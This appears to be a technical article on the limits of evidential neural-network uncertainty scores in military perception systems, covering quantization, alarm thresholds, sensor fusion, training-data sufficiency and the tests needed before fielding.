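A compressed network can stay accurate even if its vacuity values are distorted, because the predicted class depends only on which output is largest, while vacuity depends on the size of the outputs. Suppose a three-class evidential network trained with λ = 0.001 produces evidence between 0 and 1,000, and the compressed network stores this range in 256 evenly spaced levels. The smallest evidence above zero is then about 3.9, so vacuity drops from 1 to 0.43 with no possible values in between. With λ = 0.0001 and a range up to 10,000, it drops from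 1 to 0.07.

Even spacing therefore gives the coarsest vacuity values where vacuity changes fastest, which is also where unfamiliar inputs should fall. In the second case, any alarm threshold between 0.07 and 1 would have the same effect of separating inputs with no evidence from all the others.

Two changes could reduce the problem. The network could compute its Dirichlet parameters with an exponential function, as some evidential networks do. If the 256 levels cover raw outputs from −10 to 10, neighbouring levels differ by only about 8% in the resulting parameter, provided the exponential itself uses higher precision. Jia and colleagues used ReLU instead because their software library supports it and runs it efficiently. Alternatively, an engineer could keep just the output layer at 32 bits. With 640 features and ten classes, its weights would take about 26 KB instead of 6 KB. That increase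 is negligible for a 5 MB network but not for a microcontroller with 128 KB of working memory.

Ordinary confidence also loses detail, because 0.9990 and 0.9995 round to the same level if the 256 levels cover probabilities from 0 to 1. An engineer should choose thresholds for either score using the compressed network on the actual device, because a threshold chosen before compression may flag different images afterwards.

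## What can a military perception system use the score for?

A military perception system can use an evidential score to choose which images a person should check first. It can also raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold set on field data. But a commander cannot use a standard evidential score to judge how much evidence supports a classification, and engineers cannot use it to judge when they have enough training data. Two of the method's three developers meant the score to represent the amount of relevant training data, not just to rank images.

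### The defence research programme

Lance Kaplan, who co-developed the 2018 method, led a team at the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL). In an August 2018 briefing, *Uncertainty-Aware AI&ML for Effective Decision Making*, he named the next generation of combat vehicles as the main Army priority for this research. The obstacles he listed included small training sets, deception by opponents and very tight limits on size, weight and power. The evidential network in the briefing was trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters.

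The work was part of the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), a US–UK programme that ran from 2016 to 2021. The programme brought together ARL, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and an IBM-led group of universities and companies. DAIS ITA's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* credits Cardiff University and ARL with the work on evidential networks. It claims that an evidential target classifier can alert decision makers when its recommendations are no longer reliable, for example because the environment has changed since training. Decision makers could then "rely on the system only when it is reliable".

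According to the same summary, researchers had tested the initial methods on simulated and academic data and still needed relevant military data sets. In its final report, DAIS ITA (2021) repeats the claim and the caveat, and describes the whole programme as basic research.

Dstl then paid for £246,977 of work by IBM and Cardiff, which its *Call-Off Tasking Form* schedules between September 2021 and March 2022. One task was to apply evidential learning to a Ministry of Defence scenario, together with a technique that highlights what a network responds to in live video or sound. The plan was to test whether these tools help operators judge how far to trust a system. The form lists planned experiments and reports, but no results. ARL and Cardiff researchers continued this line of research in *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

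### Tests on vehicles, infrared and radar

The most relevant test on vehicles is in *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023), which ARL helped to fund and an ARL researcher co-authored. Its network predicts traction, the ratio of a robot's achieved speed to its commanded speed. The network uses a density-based evidential method like those of Charpentier and colleagues, rather than the 2018 loss. The route planner avoids terrain whose features have low density in the training data. This improved the success rate in simulation and reduced human interventions in tests with real robots.

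These results support density estimation more clearly than they support the Dirichlet mathematics. On simulated terrain, learning the density together with the traction predictor raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ground from 0.665 to 0.802. Making the loss depend on the spread of the Dirichlet distribution raised it further, to 0.834, but that gain is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.07.

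In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on seven military classes from a public US Army data set of infrared vehicle images. They then tested whether the classifiers' scores could reject four unknown classes: pickups, SUVs, T-72 tanks and ZSU-23 anti-aircraft vehicles. The highest class probability of a well-trained ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.796, and two specialised methods reached 0.760 and 0.560. The researchers' own method, which adds a second network, reached 0.897.

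The comparison did not include an evidential network, although the data set would allow the kind of test that DAIS ITA said was missing. The baseline figures may also be unreliable. In the same table, each of the three competing methods has the same digits for CIFAR-10 accuracy and AUROC, such as 78.13% and 0.7813, which suggests a copying error.

Researchers have also applied evidential methods to synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes recorded along a flight path. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) uses evidential uncertainty to help a detector adapt to radar images of a different resolution, and calls this application largely unexplored. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists warnings about unfamiliar targets as a direction for future research.

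None of these papers or programme documents describes a fielded system that uses an evidential score.

### What each use requires

| Use | What it requires | Can a standard evidential score supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing images for a person to review | A ranking | Often, but an ordinary classifier may do as well |
| Handing control to a person above a threshold | A ranking and a stable scale | Only with a threshold set on current field data |
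| Passing a stated probability to a fusion system or commander | A quantity | Class probabilities after checking; vacuity no |
| Showing that there are enough training data | A quantity | No |

### Choosing images for a person to review

Suppose a drone records 10,000 detections in a day, 100 of them show unfamiliar objects, and an analyst has time to check 200. The analyst can check the 200 with the highest vacuity scores, however high or low those scores are.

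The number of unfamiliar objects on the analyst's list depends heavily on how well the score ranks them. If scores for familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 would put about 40 of the unfamiliar objects on the list. A detector with an AUROC of 0.796, like the ordinary infrared classifier, would put about 18 on it, and random selection would put 2.

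An analyst who receives images from two drones should not rank them together by vacuity unless both drones run the same network. If one network's scores lie between 0.0003 and 0.003 and the other's between 0.1 and 0.5, every image from the second drone would rank above every image from the first. Ranking each drone's images separately and taking the top 100 from each avoids this.

The 2018 loss can also give ambiguous images a high vacuity, so the list might fill up with distant thermal smudges that the analyst cannot identify either. Spending part of the review time on randomly chosen images would also help, because an unfamiliar object that resembles a known vehicle can have a low score and would otherwise never reach the analyst.

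### Handing control to a person

An alarm threshold is harder to use because the number of alarms depends on the scores themselves. In this hypothetical example, 1% of 10,000 detections are unfamiliar, and the threshold catches 60% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

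Only 60 of the 555 flags, about one in nine, are correct. If each flag takes ten seconds to check, the operator spends about an hour and a half on them, mostly looking at familiar vehicles. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.91. That is slightly better than the best infrared result that Cuellar and colleagues reported, so the false alarms are not due to a bad detector.

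Most flags are false because unfamiliar objects are rare. If 10% of the detections were unfamiliar, the same detector would produce 600 true flags and 450 false ones. At 1%, half the flags would be true only if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 0.6% while the detector still caught 60% of unfamiliar objects. Some of the 495 false flags may still be useful because they mark familiar vehicles that the network has misclassified.

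The alarm also misses 40 unfamiliar objects, which make up 0.4% of the 9,445 detections it does not flag. That is a worthwhile drop from 1%, but it falls short of DAIS ITA's claim that decision makers could rely on the system only when it is reliable.

Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. In EVORA, the robot takes a different route, so a false alarm causes a detour. A false alarm that hands control to a remote driver is much more disruptive, especially if the driver needs several seconds to understand the situation. For a weapon, a missed flag could lead to an attack on the wrong object.

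### Retraining or moving to another theatre

Retraining with a different λ can make an old threshold useless. If engineers lower λ from 0.01 to 0.001 for a ten-class network, an alarm set at a vacuity of 0.12 for the old version might never sound with the new one. An operator could easily mistake the lack of alarms for good performance.

Engineers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold at a percentile. Cai and colleagues suggest using the densities of all the training features, so that a chosen percentage of the training terrain falls below the threshold. The threshold then adjusts automatically when the network or its scale changes. Held-out images would be safer than training images, because a density model may assign unusually high densities to the examples it learned from.

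A percentile from old data is not enough after a move to another theatre, because new soil, vegetation, temperatures and camera settings can change the scores the same network gives to familiar vehicles. The next table continues the hypothetical example, assuming that all scores rise or fall by one standard deviation.

| Scores in the new theatre | True flags | False flags | Missed | Share of flags that are real |
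|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | 495 | 40 | 1 in 9 |
| Higher | 89 | 2,569 | 11 | 1 in 30 |
| Lower | 23 | 40 | 77 | More than 1 in 3 |

The operator would probably notice the rise, because the system would flag more than a quarter of all detections. The fall is more dangerous, because the alarm would seem to have improved while it missed 77 of the 100 unfamiliar objects. The operator would see fewer flags, and a much larger share of them would be correct.

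A unit can monitor the share of flagged detections without any labels. In this example, the share would be 5.6% normally, 27% after the scores rise and 0.6% after they fall. But it would also reach 27% if the scores stayed the same and 39% of detections were unfamiliar. Someone has to inspect a sample to tell whether the familiar vehicles look different or the new theatre contains many unfamiliar ones.

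### Passing a probability to a fusion system or commander

A fusion system combines reports from several sensors and needs a weight for each one, so a ranking is not enough. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018) designed a two-layer system for this purpose in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*. In the lower layer, an evidential network classifies raw sensor data and passes its beliefs and vacuity to a higher layer that reasons about the situation.

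In their example, a commander has to send medical supplies through a divided city by one of three routes. A camera watches a market for violence, and the higher layer combines its output with other observations to estimate the safety of each route. In Kaplan's briefing, when the camera network reports violence with a belief of 0.95 and a vacuity of 0.05, the estimated safety of one route has an uncertainty of 0.48. When the camera network has no evidence, no route has an uncertainty above 0.13. The report of violence probably increases the uncertainty because the system has little historical data on route safety during violence.

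The higher layer's mathematics treats evidence as a number of observations. With two classes, a belief of 0.95 and a vacuity of 0.05 mean 38 observations of violence and none of normal activity. This is the optimal output for every clear, familiar image of violence when an evidential network is trained with the standard log-loss and full penalty and λ is 1/38. If λ is 0.1, the belief is 0.83 and the vacuity is 0.17, so the commander would receive a different assessment even though the camera network had learned from the same images.

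The choice of λ can even reverse a combined classification. Suppose an infrared network assigns 90% of its evidence to "tank", a radar network assigns 90% of its evidence to "truck", and the fusion system adds up their evidence. These are the results at the exact optimum:

| λ, infrared | λ, radar | Evidence for tank | Evidence for truck | Combined probability of tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90 + 1 | 10 + 9 | 0.82 |
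| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9 + 10 | 1 + 90 | 0.18 |

The training data and each network's split of evidence between the classes are the same in both rows. The network with the smaller λ prevails because it outputs ten times as much evidence. Kaplan and colleagues' higher layer uses a more complicated rule that also depends on the amount of evidence. In their simulations, that layer's uncertainty described the actual errors well, but the probabilities were learned from limited historical data, where there are real observations to count.

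Class probabilities are easier to justify because engineers can check them against labels. About 80% of the field images to which a network gives an 80% probability of "tank" should show tanks. If they do not, temperature scaling or a similar correction may help. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* reports that a separate ARL programme on data fusion aims to teach networks when to say "I am sure" and be right about it. Engineers can use labels to test such claims, but they cannot use one label per image to test whether a vacuity of 0.05 is correct.

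Engineers can also turn an alarm into a probability by measuring how often it flags unfamiliar and familiar objects. In the hypothetical example, a flag is 12 times as likely for an unfamiliar object as for a familiar one (60% versus 5%), so it multiplies the odds of unfamiliarity by 12. Odds of 1 to 99 become 12 to 99, or a probability of 11%. If intelligence reports suggest that 10% of vehicles in an area are unfamiliar, the probability after a flag is 57%. The factor of 12 comes from testing the alarm, so it does not depend on what vacuity means. However, the test must include unfamiliar objects similar to those in the field.

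### Deciding whether there are enough training data

Kaplan and colleagues write that the network's output should represent the amount of nearby training data in each class. If it did, engineers could keep collecting images of a vehicle until the vacuity for that vehicle was low enough. With the standard losses, they could not use vacuity to decide when to stop, because the optimal vacuity depends on λ and stays the same as the training set grows. Lowering λ could also make a small data set appear sufficient.

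EVORA's density method does not count training data either. It calculates evidence by multiplying the density of an input's features by a fixed number, which the researchers chose partly to keep the calculations numerically manageable. Suppose engineers have 10,000 measurements on dirt and 100 on vegetation, then collect ten times as many of both. The proportions stay the same, so an accurate density estimate and the evidence calculated from it would too.

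Such a score can still help engineers decide where to collect more data. If vegetation has a much lower density than dirt, vegetation is a sensible place to drive next. A ranking is enough to choose the least familiar terrain, but to decide when to stop collecting data, engineers need a measure of how much the predictions would improve with more of it.

A learning curve shows more directly whether more data would help. Engineers train ordinary networks on a quarter, a half and all of the data and measure their errors on field images. If the error rates are 12%, 9% and 7%, more data would probably help. If they are 7.2%, 7.1% and 7.0%, more of the same data probably would not, although images from new locations still might.

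Cai and colleagues increased the number of simulated traction measurements by a factor of up to 10,000, but always along the same circular paths in five training environments. With several loss functions, predictions on new terrain eventually got worse, while those on validation data from the training environments did not. A score that correctly counted measurements would have indicated growing knowledge while the predictions needed in the field got worse.

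### What a test should include

Engineers should use images from the intended sensor and theatre to set thresholds, and measure performance on a separate set. The number of images limits the precision of the result. With 500 independent familiar vehicles, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. With only 20 unfamiliar objects and a measured detection rate of 60%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A hundred frames of one vehicle count as far fewer than a hundred independent examples.

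The test should report results separately for each type of shift. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) reports that radar classifiers become much less accurate when targets are imaged from angles very different from those in training. A tank seen from a new angle is unfamiliar in a different way from a new type of vehicle, so a score might detect one change but not the other. For cameras used to detect drones, *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* identifies birds as a common cause of false detections. Other tests should cover weather, sensor resolution, new locations and deliberately altered vehicles.

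An average over unfamiliar vehicles can also hide important failures. A pickup may be easier than an unknown tank to distinguish from armoured vehicles. Cuellar and colleagues partly addressed this with additional tests, in which they trained on tracked vehicles and treated wheeled ones as unknown, then reversed the groups.

Every comparison should include the highest class probability and energy score of an ordinary classifier trained with equal care. In the infrared test, the highest class probability outperformed two methods designed to detect unknown objects. But a more accurate classifier does not necessarily detect unknown objects better. When Cuellar and colleagues used a larger network for their own method, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.822.

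Engineers should also run an ensemble on the recorded test data, even if it is too slow for the vehicle. If the ensemble detects unfamiliar objects much better than the evidential network, they have a reason to try distillation, a density method or a faster computer. *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning for hyperspectral target detection and identification* (Klein, Carr and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison between ensembles and a simple linear method, using airborne infrared data containing real targets.

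Engineers should repeat the training several times with different random starting points. EVORA's AUROC of 0.834 had a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar terrain follow bell curves of equal width and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a network with an AUROC one standard deviation below the average would detect about 26% of unfamiliar terrain, compared with about 58% for a network one standard deviation above. The vehicle will carry only one of these networks, so engineers need to test that network as well as report the average.
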